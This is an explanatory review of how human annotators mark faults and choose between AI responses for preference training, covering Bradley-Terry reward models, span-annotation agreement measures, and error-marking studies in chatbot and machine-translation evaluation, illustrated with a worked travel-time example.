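# Where human annotators locate the fault when they prefer one AI response to another

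## What a preference label records and what it leaves out

A preference label records that someone read two responses to the same prompt and judged one better. Companies that build language models collect these labels in bulk and train on them, because most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one or specify in advance what it should contain. The people who make these judgments are called annotators. Some are contractors who work from long written guidelines, and others are ordinary users whose chat window offered them two responses.

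The label covers the whole response, which may run to several hundred words, but the annotator may have based the decision on six of them, and the label doesn't record which six. Attribution means tracing the judgment back to particular spans. A span is any continuous stretch of text inside a response, from one word to several sentences. Attribution matters because a model trained on the label may learn to favor or avoid words that didn't affect the annotator's decision.

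Two common behaviours illustrate the problem. One is the hedged opening, a first sentence that expresses doubt or caution before giving the answer. The other is the late error, a mistake near the end of a response that was sound until then.

### From a choice to a changed model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show annotators pairs of responses, preferably from that model or a closely related one, and record which response each annotator prefers. Finally, they use these preferences to adjust the model. This procedure is now one stage of a longer training process, and AI systems supply some of the labels that once came from people. Outsiders do not know what share of the labels for the latest models comes from AI.

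Annotators often report more than which response they prefer. Some early projects offered an eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and some interfaces leave room for notes. Little of this reaches the model. Lambert explains that developers still reduced the eight-point answers to a binary signal before training. The preferred response also only has to be better than the other one, so both may be wrong.

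Which response an annotator prefers depends somewhat on how the researcher asks. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators judge the same material both by choosing between paired responses and by rating each response alone from 1 to 5. The two methods gave the same preference, or the same tie, in only 60% of cases.

In the usual procedure, the labels first go into a reward model, a second model that learns to give any response a numerical score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. Then

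P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that an annotator prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the annotators' choices become more probable under this formula. For a pair in which A won, training minimises −log P(A preferred). The slope of this loss with respect to the score gap is −(1 − P), so a choice the reward model already rated as very probable barely changes the model, while one it rated as improbable changes it a lot. The calculation uses the two texts and which one the annotator preferred, but not the annotator's reason for preferring it.

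The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. Both methods rely on what *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) calls a "one-bit" ranking. The label omits the annotator's reason, and training must then divide that one bit among the many words of a response, which is the problem of credit assignment.

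### One trip, two responses

Suppose a user asks how long a 300 km trip takes at 80 km/h with a 30-minute stop. The driving takes 3.75 hours and the stop adds half an hour, for a total of 4.25 hours, or 4 hours 15 minutes.

Response A reads: "I may be missing something, but the driving takes 3 hours 45 minutes, and with the stop the trip takes 4 hours 15 minutes." It opens with a hedge and gives the correct answer.

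Response B reads: "This is a simple calculation. Driving takes 300 ÷ 80 = 3.75 hours. With the stop, that makes 4.25 hours. The trip takes 4 hours 25 minutes." It sounds confident, shows its working, and is correct until the last sentence, which gives 0.25 hours as 25 minutes instead of 15.

An annotator who prefers A may have worked out the answer and found B's last line wrong. Others could give the same label because they saw that 4.25 hours and 4 hours 25 minutes do not match, without knowing which was right, because they found "This is a simple calculation" condescending and never checked a number, or because they liked A's modesty.

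A preference for B is just as ambiguous. The annotator may have disliked A's hedge, or may have read B only as far as 4.25 hours, found no error, and stopped there. The annotator may also have made B's own mistake, reading 4.25 hours as 4 hours 25 minutes, and so blamed A for its final time, which is correct and is the most important part of A.

These annotators would want different things from the next version of the model. One wants fewer hedges, another would accept any answer that shows its working, and the last would have the model convert decimal hours incorrectly. But they all record only that B beat A, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns each record into the same pressure to raise r(B) above r(A).

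### Three questions about a fault

People who ask where the fault lies in a response may be asking which span contains an error, which span the annotator names, or which span caused the choice. In the trip example, these can be three different spans. The error is in B's last line. An annotator who prefers B might name A's hedge as the reason, though B's visible working may have caused the choice.

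Whether a span contains an error is a factual question, which someone with the right knowledge can settle by doing the arithmetic, checking a source, or comparing a translation with its original. Studies in which experts mark errors in translations, or find the first wrong step in a solution, mostly deal with questions of this kind. They are much less useful for judging the hedge "I may be missing something." The hedge is not false, and whether it counts as a fault in a response that missed nothing depends on the standard that a guideline or a reader applies.

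To learn which part of a response an annotator finds at fault, a researcher has to ask, usually by having the annotator highlight passages or write a reason. The answers are good evidence of what the annotator noticed and was willing to criticise, but weaker evidence of what caused the preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly presented annotators with the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these trials, they didn't notice and justified the choice anyway. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that features the survey did not ask about, such as length and formatting, correlated with people's ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities it did ask about.

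To know whether a span caused an annotator's choice, a researcher would need to know whether the annotator would have chosen differently if only that span had changed. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this problem in terms of causal inference. Each annotator sees one version of a pair and makes one choice, so nobody observes the choice they would have made on another version. A researcher can therefore seldom say what caused a single choice, but can estimate an average effect by randomly assigning versions to many annotators.

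For the trip, that means writing four responses instead of two: hedged and right, hedged and wrong, confident and right, and confident and wrong. Comparing the two right responses isolates the effect of the hedge, and comparing the two confident ones isolates the effect of the late error. All four together also show whether these effects interact, for example whether a confident opening makes annotators less likely to catch the wrong ending. The original pair can't separate the effects, because A and B differ in both opening and ending (and in how much working they show).

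A large set of ordinary labels can show whether annotators objected to the hedge or the ending only to the extent that the two vary separately, and often such features do not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the consequences with artificial preferences that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They trained reward models on data in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on responses where the qualities pulled in opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 64.5% when the training data had no correlation to 57.8% at a correlation of 0.9. On new examples that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who ran only that ordinary test would have seen little wrong. In UltraFeedback, the public dataset they drew on, the actual correlation between the two qualities is 0.63.

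Two other kinds of evidence indirectly help explain why annotators preferred a response. Records of what annotators looked at can rule out a span of text, because the content of a sentence nobody read cannot have influenced their choice. Measurements of trained models show which features a model learned to reward, but these may only have accompanied the features annotators cared about.

### Granularity

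Granularity is the size of the unit that feedback refers to. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it by the set of targets to which a feedback value can attach. For Response B, the main options look like this:

| Unit | Possible feedback on Response B |
|---|---|
| Whole response | B is worse than A |
| Sentence | The fourth sentence contains an error |
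| Reasoning step | Division correct, addition correct, conversion wrong |
| Span | "25 minutes" is wrong |
| Token | A separate score for each token, with a low one at "25" |

A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides feedback into whole episodes, segments and individual steps, where a step is a single action. For a language model, that action is writing one token. This kind of step can be confused with a reasoning step, which is much longer, typically a line of working.

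For problems with a definite answer, outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. Under outcome supervision, an annotator marks A right and B wrong. Under process supervision, the annotator marks B's division and addition correct and its conversion wrong. A first-error label takes less work than full process supervision because the annotator marks only the earliest wrong step, which in B is the conversion. None of these formats records the hedge, because it is neither a result nor a step.

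### Measuring agreement

If two annotators blame different spans, one of them may have been careless, or they may want different things from a response. Researchers start by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same judgment. The raw percentage can be misleadingly high because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each say whether 100 responses contain a late error. Each says yes to 20, but only 10 of those are the same responses. They agree on those 10 and on the 70 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 80%. But two people who each said yes at random 20% of the time would be expected to agree on 68% of responses, with both saying yes to 4% and both saying no to 64%.

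Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Had each annotator said yes to half the responses and the pair still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement, as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, and copes with larger groups of annotators and with missing answers.

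Kappa works well for a choice between A and B, because every annotator answers the same question about the same pair, but it does not work well for highlighted spans. Suppose one annotator highlights "25 minutes" in Response B, another highlights "4 hours 25 minutes", and a third highlights the whole last sentence. All three are making the same complaint, but a measure that requires identical boundaries scores their agreement as zero. Overlap F1, a more forgiving measure, doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total that the two annotators marked. The first two annotators score 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), about 0.67, and the first and third score 0.44. A fourth annotator might make the same complaint by highlighting "4.25 hours", the figure B failed to convert, which shares no words with "25 minutes". Two people can also highlight identical words for different reasons, one because the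 arithmetic is wrong and the other because the answer should have stayed in decimals.

Correcting for chance is also harder. Kappa needs a count of the items that both annotators left unmarked, and *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020) points out that free highlighting has no well-defined count of that kind. A 40-word response contains 820 possible spans, and any two annotators will leave nearly all of them unmarked. Counting these as agreements would push the raw score close to 100% whatever the annotators did. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) adds that some annotators merge neighbouring passages that others mark separately, and calls estimating chance agreement for such tasks an open problem. One alternative is gamma, which pairs up the spans from different annotators and then scores differences in position and category. But *LLMs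 as Span Annotators* (2025) notes that gamma is undefined when either annotator marked nothing, so it leaves out cases where only one annotator saw a fault.

Scores from different measures do not share a scale, and James warns against comparing them directly. *BAIT* (2026) is a benchmark for which annotators read 50 news articles and marked wording that might trigger cognitive biases. Of nine categories, hindsight bias had the highest agreement on whether it occurred in an article (kappa 0.63) and the lowest on where it occurred (F1 0.33). People may therefore agree that a fault is present and still mark different words.

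A missing highlight is also ambiguous. CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask their annotators to mark every good and bad passage, and they point out that an annotator might well endorse a colleague's highlight if asked. Low span agreement under such instructions mixes real disagreement with things people did not bother to mark. Researchers can avoid much of this by fixing the units beforehand and asking whether each sentence contains an error. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) adopted such units in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* after finding that their annotators seldom agreed on exact boundaries. Researchers can then use kappa again, because each sentence gets a yes or a no. However, a yes for B's last sentence does not show whether the annotator objected to the 25 minutes or to something else in it.

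## Which passages annotators mark in AI responses

The simplest way to learn which words an annotator objects to is to have the annotator highlight them, and several research groups have done this since 2021. Their results differ, largely because they asked annotators for different things and scored the overlap between highlights differently. In one study, annotators agreed moderately well on which response was better but hardly at all on which passages to mark. Annotators in another study marked much the same passages but disagreed about the text as a whole.

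### Likes and dislikes in long answers

CH-Wang and colleagues had the same people mark passages and choose between responses, so their study most closely matches the question of why annotators prefer one response to another. They used GPT-4.1 to write demanding requests about individual restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, then wrote two answers to each request. One request asked for a staff training program, inspired by a customer's review, that balances "sass" with professionalism. Requests like this get long answers, and annotators can't look up a correct answer to compare them with.

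Three annotators first marked 100 responses and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers used these explanations to compile a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then read pairs of responses, highlighted what they liked and disliked, and ticked their reasons on the checklist before choosing the better response.

The annotators marked 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones in 277 responses, or about 0.5 and 4.7 per response. The number of disliked spans varied little with the source document, from 4.5 per response for research papers to 5.0 for Wikipedia pages. Many of them were probably the result of using a small model for hard requests. But annotators may also mark bad sentences more readily than good ones, in which case the nine-to-one ratio overstates how bad the responses were.

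Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in 1,448 spans, an average of 79 words per span and 415 per response. A few very large highlights may have raised the average, and some words are counted twice because annotators could like a passage's content and dislike its style. The instructions asked for highlights that would let another person check the complaint as quickly as possible, but the typical span was apparently a paragraph or a list item. A span that long could include a five-word hedge or a wrong figure that wasn't what the annotator objected to, so, like a label on a whole response, it may not show exactly where the fault is.

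The ticked reasons only partly show what annotators objected to, because annotators gave an average of 3.8 reasons per span and nothing ties a particular reason to particular words. The checklist also covers the two test behaviours, hedging and late errors, unevenly. An annotator who likes a hedge can tick that the passage acknowledges "the uncertainty involved", but one who dislikes it has no matching box and must choose "too wordy", a complaint about tone, or the statement that the passage adds nothing useful. Late errors fit the box for factually wrong statements. CH-Wang and colleagues don't report how often annotators ticked each reason or where in the responses the marks fell, so their published figures don't show whether annotators complain more about openings or endings. They said they would release the data, from which anyone could count both.

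All four annotators judged the same 100 items. Their Fleiss kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two people, was 0.47 for the choice between responses. If they chose each side about equally often, two annotators picked the same response in roughly 74% of cases. Their agreement on the exact spans and the reasons for them was negligible.

Marking added little time. Annotators took 455 seconds per pair with the full procedure and 419 seconds when they only chose. In the extra 36 seconds they marked about ten spans and ticked about forty reasons, or one span every three to four seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues think the overhead is low because comparing two long answers already forces people to read closely and reason about what they prefer. If so, the marks record thinking that would have happened anyway. But marking could also change the choice without changing the total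 time. The instructions told annotators to consider their own marks when choosing, and someone who has just marked six places red in one response and three in the other may count marks instead of comparing the responses.

### Errors checked against a source

Wu and colleagues asked a narrower question, and their annotators agreed more. For QA-Feedback, their dataset, annotators saw a factual question, some Wikipedia passages, a model's short answer and a human-written answer. They marked three types of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent material; facts that the passages contradicted or did not support; and missing information. Under the guidelines, each span had to be "as short as possible" and contain only one piece of information. About 70 people submitted a qualification task, and the researchers kept 15.

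Two annotators independently marked errors in each of 300 examples. They seldom chose the same boundaries for an error, but they usually agreed on whether a given stretch of text contained one. The percentages below come from Wu and colleagues, but the kappas are rough estimates, with chance agreement calculated from how often annotators reported each type of error in the training data.

| Error type | Unit | Agreement | Estimated kappa |
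|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 83% | 0.66 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 0.8 at most |
| Incomplete | Whole response | 85% | 0.60 |

Annotators found three quarters of the responses incomplete, so two people who marked responses incomplete at that rate without reading them would agree 62.5% of the time. The estimate for facts is an upper limit because the available counts leave out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance.

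Wu and colleagues therefore made these the units of feedback, splitting each response at its sentence ends and, for irrelevance, also at commas and semicolons. A piece counts as faulty if any part of a highlight falls inside it, so most differences in highlight boundaries disappear. In the trip example, "I may be missing something" ends at a comma, so it would be judged separately, probably as "irrelevant", since the guidelines apply that word to anything that is neither an answer nor important background. The wrong conversion in Response B would make the whole last sentence of that response count as incorrect.

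Under the annotation rules, annotators marked a passage that was both irrelevant and false only as irrelevant, which helps explain why 76% of the error spans were marked as irrelevant and 24% as false. Before training on the irrelevance marks, the researchers dropped any shorter than five words, which would have included an objection to "I think". They did this because most of the short marks carried little information or came from annotators they considered very careful or strict.

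Agreement was higher here partly because of the unit, but also because these annotators had passages to check against and a model answer beside them, while CH-Wang and colleagues asked people what they liked. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for judging whether long summaries are faithful to their sources, gives a cleaner comparison because it changed the unit but kept the question the same. When annotators judged single clauses instead of larger units, the standard deviation between their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8. Judging only half of the small units ranked the summaries much as the full set did (a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means identical order). This saves work when the goal is to rank summaries, but it misses any faults in the half that nobody read.

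Missing information is hard to highlight because there is no text to mark. Wu and colleagues judged it for the whole response and had annotators mark the source sentences that the response should have used. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts mark it in the answers. The experts, from seven fields including physics and law, compared a popular Reddit answer with one by GPT-4 for each of 698 questions and marked about 1,800 problem spans. The answers scored well for accuracy and relevance, and badly for completeness and for the usefulness of their examples and links. One expert marked the sentence "A copyright protects content" because the answer left out much of what copyright covers. The sentence is true and the expert wanted more detail after it, so a model that learned to avoid the sentence would have learned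 the wrong lesson.

### How much one annotator misses

Most span studies have one to four people per text, too few to show how much a single reader overlooks. An older study, *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), had ten. It collected 41,000 spans on 1,300 paragraphs of news text, some by journalists and the rest by GPT-3 and earlier models. The models are obsolete, but the figures on human reading are still useful. Annotators trained for the task and had to pass a test before they selected the smallest span that contained each problem, assigned it to one of ten types, rated its severity and explained it. The scheme, called Scarecrow, includes a type for bad math, which covers conversion mistakes like the one in Response B.

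The researchers used ten annotators because each person in the pilot rounds had caught only some of the problems, though most of what people marked was a real problem. They described this as low recall and high precision. In the main data, 61% of the words that at least one annotator marked as straying from the prompt also had a second annotator's mark. The figure was 30% for bad math and 12% for false facts. On average, one annotator's marks covered only 14% of the words that the other nine had marked as bad math. If people read chatbot answers in the same way, most individual annotators would miss a wrong conversion. The annotators here were looking for errors in a single paragraph, which ought to be easier than judging two long responses.

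In the same data, Krippendorff's alpha for bad math is 0.99, largely because almost no words in the collection have that label.

Precision may also be lower than the pilot suggested. Without knowing which paragraphs journalists had written, annotators marked 2.9 spans per reading in those and 3.0 in GPT-3's. Many of the marks on human text flagged claims that a reader would need to look up, which Dou and colleagues do not count as errors. But some flagged stray links and advertisements left over from web pages, and the researchers suspected that some complaints about straying from the prompt were false alarms. People who are asked to find problems tend to find some, so the figure of 4.7 disliked spans per response may partly result from asking annotators to look for them.

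### Omission or conflict

CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement between annotators on which spans to mark. They attribute this to omissions, since annotators were not asked to mark everything, and to small differences in span boundaries and checkbox choices. They therefore treat the variation as information about the range of human preferences, which they think a model should adapt to.

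If annotators' marks overlap little because each annotator left some faults unmarked, a developer can pool the marks to get a fuller list of faults for training. But if the annotators really disagreed, pooling produces a list that no single reader would endorse, and a model trained on it would avoid things that many people like.

Overlap figures cannot show whether a passage marked by only one annotator contains a real error that the others missed. In the Scarecrow data, if every fact marked as false really was false, and each of ten readers independently had the same chance of noticing any given one, that chance would have to be about 3% to produce the observed 12% overlap. Such a low rate is possible for obscure facts, since Dou and colleagues asked annotators to mark only what they knew to be wrong. But the overlap could be just as low if single readers had objected by mistake to sentences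 that the other nine had read and found fine.

Omission is a less complete explanation than it first appears, given CH-Wang and colleagues' own data. An annotator who highlights 415 words of a 600-word response has marked more than two thirds of it, which leaves little out. With spans that long, differences in where they start and end would be enough to make exact matches rare. A measure of partial overlap would be more informative, but CH-Wang and colleagues do not report one.

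Better evidence comes from work in which someone later checked the marks. *LLMs as Span Annotators* compared people with language models on several tasks. In one, people and models highlighted errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from tables of data, so the marks could be checked against the tables. The strongest models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. They did worse at marking propaganda techniques in news articles, where the best model's agreement score (gamma) was 0.16, compared with 0.31 among earlier expert annotators. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Marking a thousand texts cost about $500 with people and $3.60 with o3-mini.

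The researchers then examined 216 of the models' marks from the two tasks without knowing which model had made them, and judged about half correct. Human marks covered 51% of the characters in these correct marks, but only 24% if the error category also had to match. So people had left about half of this text unmarked and had often put the rest in a different error category.

That poor overlap led the researchers to check 108 human marks on the data reports as well. They judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct, 17 in the wrong category, 31 incorrect, and 7 impossible to decide. More than a quarter of the marks were mistakes, even though the annotators had passed a qualification test. Simple error is therefore another explanation for low overlap, alongside omission and conflict. The audit reveals less about real differences in taste, because a table of football results leaves less room for them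 than a request for a staff training program does.

An experiment could test whether annotators mark different passages in responses of that kind because they leave things out or because they want different things. Each annotator would first mark a response alone, then later see the spans colleagues had marked, with their reasons, and accept or reject each complaint. Some complaints would have to be decoys, attached to passages nobody had marked, because people tend to agree with whatever they are shown. If annotators left things out, they should accept their colleagues' complaints far more often than the decoys. If they want different things, they should reject many of the real complaints. The 100 items that all four of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked would suit this experiment well. Looking for passages that one person liked and another disliked would be easier but would not reveal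 much, because only one mark in ten was a like, so such clashes would be rare even among people with opposite tastes.

### Similar passages, different verdicts

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this experiment because its annotators met to discuss their marks. The paper collects definitions of "slop", a popular word for low-quality text that seems machine-made, from 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy. It turns these definitions into a list of faults, including irrelevance, thin content, repetition and unsuitable tone. Five professional copy-editors applied the list to the same 20 texts and then compared their marks. They disagreed mostly about terminology and how thorough to be, for instance whether to mark every fault or only the most salient, and seldom about the passages themselves. This supports the omission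 reading, at least for annotators who share a profession and a guide.

Three of the editors then marked news articles and short answers to search queries, some written by people and most by models. For each text, they first said whether it was slop and then marked the faults. In the news articles, between 64% and 80% of one editor's spans overlapped with a span marked by the other editor in the pair. Agreement on whether a text was slop was close to chance, with kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs. Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable when one answer is much more common, was only 0.07 to 0.21.

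This is the reverse of CH-Wang and colleagues' result, partly because the scoring differed. They looked for exact matches, while Shaib and colleagues counted any overlap and did not correct for the overlap that occurs by chance when an article has many highlights. The editors in Shaib and colleagues' study also had a common guide and several rounds of discussion.

Labeling a text slop also differs from choosing between two responses. To apply the label, an editor has to decide how many faults are too many, and two editors who see the same faults can set that limit differently. Choosing between responses requires no such limit, so a strict annotator and a lenient one can both see that A has fewer problems than B. Differing limits would explain why Shaib and colleagues' editors agreed on so many of the marked passages but so seldom on the label. This explanation also fits their finding that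 texts with more marked spans were more likely to be labeled slop (a correlation of 0.63 overall, 0.70 for news and 0.51 for the short answers). In news, the faults associated with the label were mainly problems of style, relevance and thin content. In the short answers, factual errors and poor structure predicted it best, so a late error would probably matter more there than a clumsy opening.

Shaib and colleagues also gave the editors' guide to GPT-5 and asked it to mark the same faults. Its precision and recall, measured by characters, were both below 0.2, and adding a few worked examples barely helped. When they prompted it separately for each fault, GPT-5 marked something in 80% of the news articles, compared with 82% for the editors, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83. A program that flagged 80% of the articles at random would score about the same, though Shaib and colleagues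 read the result as broad agreement on which articles contain faults. Language models, at least those from 2025, therefore seem to locate faults tolerably when there is a table to check against and poorly when the fault is a matter of style.

### From a marked passage to a choice

A marked span shows that the annotator noticed the passage and was willing to criticise it. In the best cases, a second person can confirm that something is wrong there. But the marked passage may not have decided the annotator's choice. An annotator might mark a wrong conversion in Response B and a hedge in Response A, then prefer A for a reason they didn't mark in either response.

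Sachdeva and colleagues' experts may have done something like this. They preferred GPT-4's answer over the Reddit answer in about 81% of cases. GPT-4's answers did have fewer marked faults, but the researchers suggest that their fluent and persuasive style also contributed. None of the study's five fault categories covers fluency or persuasiveness, so if style did sway the experts, their marks would not show it, and anyone who trained a model on the marks would attribute the preference to completeness and references. Agreement between experts was also low on the small share of questions that several of them judged, with alpha averaging 0.36 and ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law.

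A close match between marks and choices wouldn't show that the marked words caused the choices, whichever task came first. Shaib and colleagues asked for the verdict first, so their editors may have looked for faults to justify it. CH-Wang and colleagues asked for the marks first, so their annotators may have chosen a response to fit their marks. Counting how often the response with fewer disliked spans won would still be useful, because if it often lost, the marks would clearly be missing something important.

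A stronger test is to rewrite only the disliked span, with a rewrite of similar size elsewhere as a control, and ask new annotators which version they prefer. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, did part of this. They hired professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and sorted what the writers objected to into seven kinds of fault, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. When other experts compared versions, they largely preferred the text that a fellow expert had edited, so the faults that professional writers find are not just personal dislikes. But an editor who cuts a cliché will usually also tighten the sentence around it and fix the next one, and a preference for the edited paragraph does not show which change caused it. CH-Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating each complaint by having a model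 repair disliked spans one at a time. However, they used the results to train models and did not ask annotators whether each repair improved the response.

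## What translation studies show about marking errors

Translation researchers have spent about twenty years comparing ways to ask people how good a translation is. Organisers of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where developers enter their systems in a shared test, have at various times asked people to score whole translations, rank competing ones, and mark individual errors. Researchers have also tried several of these methods on the same translations, sometimes with the same annotators, so they can check whether the errors people mark account for their overall judgments.

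The choice of evaluation method can change which system ranks first. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in the output of top systems from the 2020 contest. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. But the study changed both the annotators and the method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from marking errors.

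### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

Freitag and colleagues used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that dates from 2014. The annotator compares a translation with its source one segment at a time (a segment is one or more sentences) and can see the rest of the document. On finding an error, the annotator highlights it as tightly as possible and chooses a type from a list that includes mistranslation, omission, grammar and awkward style. The annotator then rates the error as major if it significantly changes the meaning and minor if it doesn't. Nobody gives an overall score. Instead, a formula adds up the penalties:

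penalty = 5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors)

A minor punctuation error costs only 0.1, and a passage too garbled to count as a translation costs 25.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Chinese news report about tourism in Singapore. One translation refers to the "new crown epidemic", a literal rendering of the Chinese name for COVID-19. This major mistranslation carries a penalty of 5 points, and a minor grammar error brings the total to 6. The other translation has two slightly unnatural phrases and one minor mistranslation, for a total of 3. It scores better even though it has more errors, because the errors are weighted by severity.

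The formula treats a judgment about a text as the sum of judgments about its spans. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, point out that if a text with two major errors appears twice in a row, the penalty doubles from 10 to 20, though the translation is no worse. They add that a single mistake can be penalized twice if it affects two separate words and the annotator marks both.

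### Adding an overall score

Kocmi and colleagues proposed a simpler method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark each error and its severity but not its type, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. WMT used ESA for its 2026 human evaluation, in which annotators marked 561,481 spans, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human. Eight bilingual speakers and ten translators used ESA in separate runs, and ten people with MQM experience used MQM. The typical ESA annotator took 34 seconds per segment and the typical MQM annotator took 49, which the researchers report as a 32% reduction. Pooling all the judgments for each method gives 29 and 38 seconds, a 23% reduction.

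ESA also had higher agreement, but the comparison was uneven. Scores from the two ESA groups had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for MQM. Both ESA groups used the same interface, whereas the MQM figure compares the new annotators with WMT's earlier ones, who used a different tool and marked 3.37 errors per segment, compared with the new annotators' 0.53. When Kocmi and colleagues had annotators repeat the task two months later, ESA scores were more stable than MQM scores on one measure (a Pearson correlation of 0.40, against 0.19) and less stable on another (a Kendall correlation of 0.15, against 0.21). The MQM annotators' new error marks overlapped with their old ones only 29% of the time.

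ESA annotators produce both spans and an overall score, so Kocmi and colleagues could compare the two. They applied an MQM-style formula to the ESA spans, then checked whether the result or the annotator's own score came closer to WMT's earlier MQM scores. The figures are Kendall correlations, where 1 would mean the same order throughout:

| ESA annotators | Overall score | Calculated from spans alone |
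|---|---|---|
| Bilingual speakers | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| Translators | 0.250 | 0.236 |

The annotators' own scores did better than the calculated scores in both groups, though only slightly among translators. This is surprising because the WMT scores were sums of span penalties, which should have favored the calculated scores. Annotators may weigh errors more finely than a penalty of 5 or 1 allows, or they may react to problems they don't mark.

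There is good evidence that annotators lower scores for problems they don't mark. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, producing sentences like "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower in 86% of cases but marked the nonsense in only 56%, so in at least 30% of cases they gave it a lower score without marking the damage. Some of those differences will be chance, since people rarely give exactly the same score twice, but the average score fell by 27 points. MQM annotators, who can lower a score only by marking something, marked the nonsense in 76% of cases. People seem to mark less when they can register a complaint another way. Annotators who highlight passages in chatbot responses and then choose the better response can always register a complaint through their choice, so a passage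 that nobody marked may still have decided it.

Some faults don't belong to any one span. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) built Korean documents from segments by different translation systems, so politeness and terminology could change between sentences. Three researchers compared passages from these documents with passages by a single system and identified the consistent one in 89 of 102 pairs. Ten professional translators then judged both kinds of document with ESA. They had instructions to mark inconsistencies but didn't know about the mixing. They marked 2.37 errors per segment in the mixed documents and 2.31 in the consistent ones, and gave the mixed ones slightly higher scores.

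Kim and colleagues conclude that the annotators perceived the inconsistency but had nowhere to record it. Their evidence is that scores for isolated segments predicted scores for mixed documents much better than they predicted scores for consistent documents, which suggests that the mixing changed how people judged. But the people who spotted the inconsistency were not the annotators, and they had been asked directly about consistency. The annotators may have missed it while working one segment at a time. A chatbot response that opens with a hedge and then answers with complete confidence could have the same kind of fault, since neither sentence is wrong by itself.

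### One translation at a time, or two

Preference labels come from comparing two responses, but MQM annotators normally see one translation at a time. Song and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. They had professional translators judge news translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing between two on a five-point scale without marking anything. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. The researchers chose pairs of systems of similar quality.

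| | Marking one at a time | Marking side by side | Choosing without marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, calculated on annotators' judgments of which translation is better or whether they tie. Where annotators marked errors, the penalties for those errors determine the winner. Marking side by side gave the highest agreement, but all the figures are low, partly because the paired translations were so close. Experts also struggled to agree in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024). Six experts chose between GPT-4's translation and a professional's for 40 texts. On average,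 two experts agreed on 62% of the texts, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

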